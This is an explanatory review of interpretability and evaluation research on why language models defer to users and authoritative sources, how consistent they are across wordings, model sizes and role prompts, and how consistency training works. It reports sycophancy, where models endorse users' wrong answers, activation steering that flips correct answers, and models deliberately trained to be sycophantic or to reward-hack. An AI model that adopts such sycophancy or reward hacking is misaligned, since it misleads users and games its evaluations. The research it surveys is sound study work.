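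They averaged a model's activations over many questions without a note, then over the same questions with a wrong claim from the source, and subtracted the first average from the second. This difference, scaled to length 1, is the *source direction*. They fitted a *user direction* in the same way from prompts in which the user made the claim. As a control, they fitted an *assistant direction*, the difference between the model's activations when it responds in its default manner and when it plays other characters.

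To remove a direction v from an activation h, they used this formula:

h′ = h − α(h·v)v

The product h·v measures how far h extends along v, and α sets how much of that to remove. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), then h·v is 3, and setting α = 1 leaves (0, 4). The prompt stays the same, but the model continues from the altered activations. The table shows how removal with α = 1 changed the rate of wrong answers, in percentage points.

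| Model | Direction removed | Source makes the wrong claim | User makes the wrong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| | Assistant | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| | Assistant | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |
| | Assistant | −0.7 | +2.7 |
| OLMo-2 | Source | −65.9 | −46.5 |
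| | User | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| | Assistant | −70.1 | −6.5 |

In Qwen3.5, each direction mainly affects agreement with the speaker it came from. Removing the source direction made GPT-OSS agree with wrong users slightly more often, so the removal doesn't just make the model more accurate. The separation is weaker in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user at least as much as removing the user direction did.

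These differences are surprising because the two directions are almost the same. Their cosine is 0.91 in Qwen3.5, 0.90 in OLMo-3.1 and 0.995 in GPT-OSS. Removing the source direction from GPT-OSS therefore also removes about 99% of the squared length of the user direction. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both directions mostly record that someone has endorsed an answer, and that the small remainder carries the speaker's effect. They did not isolate the shared part, so this is a guess.

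#### What else a direction may contain

A direction fitted this way captures every consistent difference between the two sets of prompts. Prompts with a source note are longer than prompts without one, and only they name an answer. The source prompts also differ from the user prompts in wording and in where the claim appears.

Kumar and Chopra narrowed the difference by *patching*, which changes activations to resemble those from another prompt. They averaged activations over the words of the endorsement, subtracted the user average from the source average, and removed the part that both endorsements shared. They then added or subtracted the result while the model read prompts that differed only in the label "verified expert source" or "user".

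Pushing the source prompts towards the user closed 55% to 61% of the gap in agreement between the two labels in the three models tested. Pushing the user prompts towards the source raised agreement by 12 to 32 points. In Qwen3.5, patching random words changed agreement by at most about half a point. These results are better evidence of a speaker effect than the removals are, although the labels still combine identity with credentials.

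In another experiment, the researchers fitted an *authority direction* from notes endorsing both right and wrong answers and added it to prompts without a note. At the strongest settings, this flipped 59% of correct answers in OLMo-3.1, 33% in GPT-OSS, 19% in OLMo-2 and 16% in Qwen3.5. Random directions and a direction fitted after shuffling the labels changed very little, so an arbitrary disturbance doesn't explain the flips. The emotional tone of the notes doesn't explain the effect either, since removing tone alone left agreement with the source unchanged.

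Kumar and Chopra conclude that the authority direction causes deference, but nobody in those prompts had endorsed an answer, so the model had nothing to defer to. The direction may instead make the model rely less on its own knowledge. With two options, a model that ignored its knowledge completely would flip about half of its correct answers.

#### Where the method fails

In OLMo-2, removing the assistant direction reduced agreement with the source as much as removing the source direction did, and removing the user direction had no effect on agreement with the user. Kumar and Chopra therefore leave this model out of their causal claim.

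Gemma 4 often followed the notes, but changing the authority direction had almost no effect on whether it did. Removing the direction lowered agreement with a wrong source only from 58.7% to 55.8%. Adding it flipped 10.6% of correct answers in one run and 1.7% in a repeat. The direction still tracked how strongly the note was worded, so activations can record an endorsement without that record determining the answer. A researcher who only read the activations would have missed this.

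Some recoveries in other models are doubtful because of how answers were scored. After one removal, OLMo-3.1 still stated that Barack Obama was born in 1959, then added a tag with the correct year, 1961, and the scoring program counted the answer as correct. The researchers also didn't test whether models could still benefit from correct sources after losing the authority direction, so the method might make a model ignore good evidence too.

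### Where a user's opinion takes effect

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for the layer at which a user's wrong opinion changes the answer. They gave seven small open models multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam, with or without a sentence endorsing a wrong answer, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the endorsed answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These rates include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway, so they overstate how often the opinion changed a correct answer.

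The researchers also varied the user's claimed expertise and whether the opinion came from "I" or "they". This is how often each model chose the wrong answer in the prompt:

| Model | "I", beginner | "I", advanced | "They", beginner | "They", advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.0% | 39.5% | 23.5% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 45.8% | 23.9% | 35.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.6% | 61.9% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
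| OLMoE 1B-7B | 77.9% | 77.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51.3% | 58.5% | 45.8% | 47.9% |
| OPT 6.7B | 65.0% | 64.3% | 43.1% | 42.7% |
| Falcon 7B | 91.2% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 70.6% |

Every model agreed more with opinions stated with "I" than with "they". Across all expertise levels, the gap averages about 16 points by the figures in the appendix, although the main text gives 13.6. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to grammatical person, but changing the pronoun also changes whether the opinion belongs to the user or to someone else. The result therefore resembles the finding in *BASIL* that models gave extra weight to the user's own beliefs.

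They also conclude that claimed expertise has a negligible effect because models don't represent it. The table supports this only for first-person opinions, and even there Pythia agreed with advanced users 7 points more often than with beginners. When the opinion was in the third person ("they"), four of the seven models agreed with the expert 6 to 11 points more often than with the beginner, so those models must represent expertise in some form.

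As internal evidence for their conclusion, they report that Llama's average activations for different expertise levels had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.997. The source and user directions in Kumar and Chopra's study were just as similar, yet removing one had a very different effect from removing the other. High similarity therefore doesn't show that a model ignores a difference.

#### Reading the answer layer by layer

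Wang and colleagues followed the model's choice through the network using the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer. This gives a score for each option, as if the model had stopped there. They rescaled the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. For example, scores of 2, 5, 3 and 1 for A, B, C and D become 0.25, 1, 0.5 and 0.

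In Llama, the prompts with and without a user's opinion looked similar in the early layers. They separated at around layers 16 to 19 of 32, where the model began to favour the user's answer if the prompt included an opinion and the correct answer if it didn't. With an opinion in the prompt, the model never strongly favoured the correct answer. This is evidence against the idea that the model first computes the correct answer and then replaces it with the user's. However, the lens can miss information that an early layer stores in a form the final output step can't read.

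Wang and colleagues then swapped activations between the two prompts. Putting activations from the opinion-free prompt into the run with the user's opinion reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse swap raised agreement to 47%. They take this as proof that late layers cause sycophancy. But they swapped at layer 32, Llama's last, where the model has nearly finished computing its answer, so the swap mostly copies the answer from one run into the other. The 47% is also close to Llama's agreement rate when a user states an opinion. Swaps at layers 16 to 19 would better test where the opinion takes effect.

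### Irrelevant text and long inputs

Irrelevant text can weaken a correct answer without changing it. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is", which lowered the model's score for "Berlin" by 1.1. A longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. If the scores of all other words stayed the same, the odds of "Berlin" would fall by a factor of 3 with the short sentence and 10 with the longer one.

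They traced part of this effect to *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one token to another. In each model, they found about ten heads, or 1% of the total, that read the irrelevant text and contributed less to the correct answer when it was present. Preventing these heads from reading the text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy, on average across four tasks, and mostly preserved the benefit of helpful text. Replacing the activations at the last token with those from a run without the irrelevant text recovered 97.6%, but this is close to copying the answer from that run. Their analysis of the heads used irrelevant passages of only about 12 or 100 tokens, so it provides little evidence about long inputs.

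Internal evidence on length itself is thin. The most detailed comes from *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, which measures how much attention small models give to the sentence containing a code they have to find. A head's attention to all tokens adds up to 1, and the share for the evidence is:

a = exp(s) / [exp(s) + the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all other tokens j]

Here, s is the evidence's score and sⱼ is the score of another token. Suppose the evidence is a single token with a score of 5 and each neutral token has a score of −5. The evidence gets 96% of the attention among 1,000 neutral tokens and 69% among 10,000. Adding two competing tokens, each with a score of 5, to the 1,000 neutral tokens cuts the evidence's share to 33%.

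Across 126,473 trials on five models, the logarithm of 1/a explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the correct code lost, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the input length explained only 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the evidence's share of attention fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply.

The experiment never changed attention directly, so these figures don't show that lost attention causes wrong answers. They also depend heavily on contradictions in the inputs. Some of the competing sentences gave a different code for the same item, and inputs of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 of these on average. If a text gives 50 codes for the river, a model has no good basis for choosing the one the researcher marked as correct. In inputs without such contradictions, the losses were small and attention explained only 2% to 10% of the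 variation.

The same experiments cast doubt on Du and colleagues' test that hid the filler from the model. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, Qwen2.5 1.5B found the code at least 96% of the time when the filler was visible and about half the time when the filler was hidden. Training rarely or never includes such a long gap in the position numbers, so the gap may cause the loss, rather than the length. On MMLU questions, the same model scored 59.1% without filler. With 4,096 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with hidden text and 36.0% with spaces.

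A few researchers have changed attention directly. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) boosts attention to the prompt just enough to offset the share it loses as more text follows. In a model at the start of training, this stopped the prompt's influence from fading. In the trained model, some fading remained when every head got the same boost, and the influence grew with length when each head got its own. The attention a head gives to the prompt is therefore a poor measure of the information it carries. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) similarly concludes that function words such as "the" and "of" help a model process long inputs through information stored in their activations, not the attention they receive. If that is right, giving the evidence more attention won't necessarily restore a lost answer.

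## Comparisons across model sizes and families

In the number-sequence test, gpt-4 was more consistent than text-davinci-003. It was also more accurate, which could explain the difference, so the result may not mean that larger or newer models are steadier in general. To isolate the effect of size, researchers need models that are alike in other ways. These are hard to find because developers usually change the size, training data and training method together.

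### Accuracy raises agreement by itself

If a model answers a question correctly with probability a, two independent answers are both correct with probability a². This is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.81 at 90%. Two wrong answers can also match. If they coincide with probability c, then:

P(two answers agree) = a² + (1 − a)²c

| Accuracy | Wrong answers never match | Match half the time | Always match |
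|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 53.5% | 58% |
| 90% | 81% | 81.5% | 82% |

A model whose accuracy improves from 50% to 90% will give the same answer across versions of a prompt far more often, even if it is no less sensitive to irrelevant changes.

The formula a² treats all questions as equally hard. But a model with 50% accuracy might always get the easy half right and the hard half wrong, so both answers would be right on 50% of questions, not 25%. When the prompt stays the same, differences in difficulty can only raise this share, so a² is a minimum and real models usually score well above it. A fair comparison needs models with similar accuracy, or at least models from one family with accuracy reported alongside consistency.

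### Nine open models on the same questions

Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) published both figures for nine open models in *SCORE*. They tested the models on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU-Pro and AGIEval, and on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They varied the wording of the instructions (ten versions) and the order of the options, and also ran one prompt five times at a temperature of 0.7. Their consistency score is the share of all pairs of answers to a question that match, a measure taken from *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2024).

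The table gives the results on MMLU-Pro. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The accuracy figures come from the rewording test.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistent when reworded | Consistent when options move | Consistent on reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.8% | 79.8% | 83.1% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.7% | 72.0% | 76.6% | 74.8% |
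| Mistral Large 123B | 63.6% | 70.2% | 79.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2 72B | 62.1% | 72.2% | 76.2% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 59.1% | 70.8% | 76.1% | 79.8% |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 49.4% | 53.3% | 61.6% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 47.9% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 41.3% | 49.1% | 65.9% | 92.5% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 41.0% | 46.7% | 58.6% | 47.2% |

Across the nine models, consistency under rewording has a 0.98 correlation with accuracy, so size and family explain little beyond accuracy. Consistency across reruns has a correlation of only 0.56 with accuracy, mainly because of Qwen2 7B. It is the smallest model in the table and one of the least accurate, but it repeats its answer more often than any other.

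Llama 3.1 8B is a good comparison for Qwen2 7B because their accuracy is similar. On reruns, Llama is consistent 54.4% of the time and Qwen2 7B 92.5%, but the two are almost equal under rewording. Qwen2 7B may choose a letter immediately while Llama reasons first, which gives random sampling more chances to change the answer. This would fit Qwen2 7B's lower rerun consistency on MATH (68.3%), where it has to write out a solution, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it. A researcher who tested only reruns would pick Qwen2 7B as the steadiest model, even though half of its answers change with the wording.

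Newer versions aren't always more consistent. Llama 3.1 70B is 6.6 points more accurate than Llama 3 70B, which has the same size and developer, but it is only 1.2 points more consistent under rewording and 5 points less consistent on reruns.

Nalbandyan and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't reliably predict consistency. Their examples compare models from different families or versions, such as Mistral Large 123B and Llama 3.1 70B, which have nearly the same overall consistency on MMLU-Pro. Within a single family and version, the larger model is more consistent under rewording in all 12 comparisons in their data, which cover four steps up in size (two for Llama 3.1 and one each for Mistral and Qwen2) on each of three datasets. The larger model is also more accurate in all 12, so these results can't separate the effect of size from that of accuracy.

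### Why studies of size disagree

In *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Lai, Zhang and Nissim (2025) report that larger models are more consistent overall. They tested 12 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems, varying the order of the worked examples, the wording of the question and the language (11 in total). All the models scored above 0.9 out of 1 for consistency when the examples changed order, and all were least consistent across languages.

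The consistency score for a question is the share of answers that match the most common one. The most common answer is at least as frequent as the correct one, so a model's average score can't be lower than its average accuracy. Across the 11 languages, Llama 3.1 averaged 62.5% accuracy with 8 billion parameters and 82.9% with 70 billion. The larger model's lowest possible consistency score is therefore about 20 points higher because of its accuracy alone.

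Another problem with the rewriting test is that each model rewrote the questions itself. Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy on competition problems fell from 63.2% to 23.8% when it was given only its own rewritten versions. Lai and colleagues found that rewriting sometimes lost information, so some answers probably changed because the question had changed.

Campese and Lauriola, in *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, studied 11 models with 3.8 to 235 billion parameters. They reworded factual questions in six languages and used embeddings to measure how similar each model's answers were. They report in their introduction that larger and more accurate models give more similar answers, but the correlations are modest. Similarity had a correlation with size of 0.42 across all languages and 0.49 in English, and a correlation with accuracy of 0.39 across all languages and 0.64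 in English. With only 11 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.60 to be statistically significant, so only the correlation with accuracy in English is significant.

Their results for individual families are more useful:

| Family | Size | Accuracy | Similarity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 3.8B to 14B | 26.0% to 27.3% | 41.7 to 47.3 |
| GPT-OSS | 20B to 120B | 29.2% to 29.9% | 41.3 to 49.9 |
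| Apertus | 8B to 70B | 21.5% to 31.5% | 45.4 to 51.6 |
| Qwen3 | 80B to 235B | 35.1% to 41.3% | 49.1 to 46.1 |

The GPT-OSS comparison comes closest to testing the effect of size at equal accuracy, and the larger model's answers were clearly more similar to each other. Phi-4 shows a similar pattern. This is some evidence that size matters apart from accuracy, but embeddings also reflect style, so the larger models may only be phrasing their answers more uniformly. In Qwen3, the largest model was the most accurate, but its answers were less similar to each other than the 80B model's.

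The conclusions differ partly because the researchers looked for different things. Lai and colleagues describe an overall trend, while Nalbandyan and colleagues point out exceptions to one, so their findings can both hold. The researchers also used different measures, and a chosen letter, a final number and an embedding respond differently to a change of wording.

Larger models may be more likely to change their answers when the prompt includes the user's own answer or opinion, even if rewording the question affects them less. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Wei and colleagues in which sycophancy increased with model size.

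### A moral questionnaire under role prompts

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave 15 models from six families the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to measure how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Its 30 questions ask for ratings from 0 to 5 and have no right answers, so the comparison doesn't depend on accuracy. The researchers told each model to role-play 100 characters, one at a time, and asked every question ten times per character at a temperature of 0.1, for a total of 30,000 requests per model.

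The roles had large effects. Averaged over the models, the authority score was 2.55 without a role, 4.58 with one character and 1.64 with another. A model playing a character should answer as that character would, so these changes aren't mistakes.

Costa and colleagues separate two kinds of variation. A model gives ten ratings for each character and question. Let μ be the average of these ten ratings and σ their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from μ.

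- *Robustness* is R = 1/σ̄, where σ̄ is the average of σ over all characters and questions. It measures how well the model repeats itself when the role stays the same.
- *Susceptibility*, S, is the standard deviation of μ across the characters, averaged over the questions. It measures how much the role changes the answer.

If three characters have average ratings of 1, 3 and 5 on a question, the standard deviation across them is 1.63. If all three average 3, it is zero.

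| Model | Robustness (R) | Average σ | Susceptibility (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.009 | 0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.0 | 0.011 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.7 | 0.036 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.100 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.069 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 11.3 | 0.088 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 12.3 | 0.081 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 9.8 | 0.103 | 0.79 |
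| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.078 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.218 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.4 | 0.229 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.1 | 0.245 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.306 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.302 | 0.77 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.3 | 0.300 | 0.92 |

Models differ much more in robustness (how consistent their answers are across reruns) than in susceptibility (how much their answers shift when the speaker changes). The most robust model is about 33 times as robust as the least, while the most susceptible is only 1.6 times as susceptible as the least. The two measures are unrelated, with a correlation of −0.03. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 answers far more consistently across reruns than Grok 4, yet a change of role shifts both models' answers by almost the same amount.

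The 33-fold range comes from small differences in ratings. If one rating in ten differs from the others by a single point, σ is 0.32. Grok 4 behaves roughly as if this happened for every character and question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as if it happened for about 3% of them. The range also depends on the low temperature. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 changes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two ratings to about 0.98 and 0.02. At 0.1, the measure therefore mostly reflects near-ties between ratings, and every model's robustness grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero.

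#### Whether post-training explains the difference

Model family accounts for 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale). With six families and 15 models, it would account for about 36% even if the robustness scores were random, because family averages always fit some of the noise. Fewer than one in 50,000 random shuffles of the family labels accounted for as much variation as the real grouping. The researchers found no effect of model size. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was almost three times as robust as the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-4o Mini was more robust than GPT-4o.

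Costa and colleagues infer from this that robustness depends mainly on *post-training*, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. The difference between families is convincing, but post-training is only one of several possible explanations. Models from one developer usually share training text and design as well as post-training. They also run on the same company's servers, where batching, number formats and the handling of the temperature setting affect how often an answer repeats. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 are mixture-of-experts models, which may vary more between runs for reasons unrelated to moral training.

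The sample is also too small to show what models in a family share across generations. Five of the six families have only two models each, usually from the same generation. Other experiments have found large differences within the Claude family, between Sonnet 3 and Sonnet 3.5 when the asker changed, and between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 when the user suggested an answer. If Costa and colleagues had included several generations of Claude, family might have explained less of the variation.

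The paper offers a more specific guess about Claude's high robustness. Anthropic trains Claude with constitutional AI, a method in which the model criticises and revises its own replies according to a list of principles. The paper suggests that this practice gives the model a clearer idea of how people with other values would answer. The experiment doesn't test this, but one could do so by comparing an open model's scores before and after such training, with both versions run on the same machine.

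The study's account of susceptibility is even weaker. It concludes that susceptibility doesn't depend on model family and probably comes from the training text. But family accounts for 54% of the variation in susceptibility, compared with the 36% expected by chance. With 15 models, this difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.14), but it also isn't evidence that family has no effect. Larger versions tended to be slightly more susceptible, but the study was too small to show whether this was due to chance.

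### What kind of pressure works on which family

Model family can also affect which prompt changes unsettle answers. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compares how eight Qwen and Llama models respond to simple and emotional objections to their answers. The researchers had registered a prediction in advance for four of the models. Among these four, the simple objection unsettled more answers in both Qwen models, while the emotional one unsettled more in Llama 8B. Llama 1B showed no significant difference.

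The researchers' previous work found its largest effect in Llama 1B, where the odds of unsettling an answer were four times as high for the emotional objection. That work used one sentence for each type of objection. When the researchers averaged over five wordings of each type, the effect disappeared, so it had come from the particular sentences. Comparisons between model families have the same weakness whenever they use a single prompt for each condition.

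### Results for large and recent models

Models much larger than Llama 8B are also sensitive to wording. *ParaEval*, a scoring method from *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), accepts several wordings of each multiple-choice option instead of one. On a set of science questions, Qwen2.5 72B scored 4.4 percentage points lower in one language than in another with the usual scoring, but only 1.9 points lower with ParaEval. For Nemotron 3 120B, the gap fell from 4.0 to 2.7 points. Part of the apparent difference in knowledge therefore came from how the options were worded. These accuracy gaps don't show how many individual answers changed.

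Tests of recent commercial models are small. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3.5 397B on moral scenarios, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Ten scenarios had two wordings each, and every model gave the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine of them. But nine out of ten is compatible with a true consistency rate between about 56% and nearly 100%, so the test can't show which model is most consistent.

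In another test, ten scenarios each had three versions that differed in a demographic detail. Without reasoning, DeepSeek's verdict varied across versions in three scenarios and GPT-5.5's in two. With reasoning, each model's verdict varied in one. These differences amount to one or two scenarios. The results also can't be compared directly with those for rewording, because three versions are more likely to disagree than two. If each version independently had a 5% chance of getting an unusual verdict, two versions would disagree 9.5% of the time and three would disagree 14% of the time.

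### Training models to give the same answer

Experiments that change only a model's training provide more direct evidence than comparisons between different companies' models. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should make self-consistency an explicit training goal, because the largest models still agree too readily with users. Researchers have already tried several ways to train for it.

Zhao and colleagues trained four open models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on reworded instructions. They then had each model answer several versions of a task, rate its own answers, and learn to prefer the better ones. Consistency improved, but each model saw the correct answer while rating its own. The method therefore rewards accuracy as well as agreement, so higher accuracy could explain the gain in consistency.

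Irpan and colleagues used a method that needs no correct answers, called *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT):

1. Ask the model a question and keep its reply.
2. Add an opinion to the prompt, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
3. Train the model to give the original reply to the new prompt.

Another method trains the model to have the same activations for both prompts, instead of the same reply. In a preliminary test of this idea, copying activations from the plain prompt into a run on the prompt with the opinion raised the share of cases in which Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%.

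Both kinds of training reduced sycophancy in four Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters and in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and BCT didn't lower accuracy on MMLU. Post-training can therefore make a model's answers depend less on who is said to hold a view, which counts against any general claim that sensitivity to a speaker is fixed before that stage. However, following a user's opinion and playing a character are different tasks.

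#### The cost when the user is right

Every opinion in Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy test endorsed a wrong answer, so a model could get a perfect score by ignoring every opinion. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) checked for this in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four methods, including both of Irpan and colleagues', and tested them with hints that named either the right answer or a wrong one.

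All four methods made the models less likely to follow wrong hints, but they reduced the influence of right hints by about as much. Before these methods were applied, a model followed each kind of hint more than half the time on questions it got wrong without help. Depending on the method, the drop for right hints was between 2 percentage points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

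The models may have learned to ignore hints because only 239 of the 1,213 training hints (20%) named the right answer. On a question with four options, that is worse than guessing at random, so ignoring the hints was the best policy. Gupta and colleagues also tried training targets that took account of whether the hint was right, but this mostly weakened the whole effect. A model can't easily learn when to trust a hint if nothing in the prompt distinguishes good hints from bad ones.

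#### Steadiness that depends on position

Every hint in the training data came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved the hint to the end of the prompt, the two methods that match internal activity (activations or attention) removed less than a tenth of the wrong answers that hints caused. BCT made Llama slightly more likely to follow such hints than it was before training. So the same opinion from the same user could still change the answer if it came last.

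Part of a reinforcement learning method's apparent success in Gemma came from a bias toward option D. The method made Gemma choose D on 54% of questions without any hint. A model biased toward D will resist hints for A, B and C whether or not it has learned to judge them. Under a stricter count that allowed for this bias, the method removed only 10% of the effect of hints at the end of the prompt. In Llama, the method worked well for hints in most positions without this bias.

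A small group of attention heads carries the influence of hints to the answer. After training, resetting these heads to the values they had without the hint corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors that hints had caused. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The training had therefore weakened the hint's influence without removing the route by which it reached the answer.

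#### Making a bad habit more consistent

Consistency training starts from what the model already does, which may be wrong. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven methods on 108 models deliberately trained to have bad habits. To produce sycophancy, the researchers trained models on conversations in which a user always proposes the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. They measured how often each model confirmed wrong proposals before and after consistency training.

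Consistency training reduced this sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method, and more often made it worse. Results were better for other unwanted behaviors. Two of the methods reduced *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 80% of runs.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens habits that are already stable and weakens those that appear only under some prompts. For example, if a model confirms a user's wrong answer 70% of the time, two of its replies agree 58% of the time. It could reach perfect agreement by either always or never confirming wrong answers, but always confirming them would take a smaller change. In further tests, however, much of the improvement in the less stable habits came from training a model on its own output, even without selecting the more consistent replies, so agreement itself may have had little to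 do with the improvement.

These results are consistent with those of Irpan and colleagues, who started with ordinary models that often answered correctly until a user's opinion swayed them. For such a model, returning to its original answer is usually an improvement. Africa and Mani's models had learned to confirm whatever a user proposed, so their own replies were less reliable. A developer would need to check how good a model's answers are without the user's opinion before using this kind of training, and test the model afterwards with both correct and incorrect opinions.
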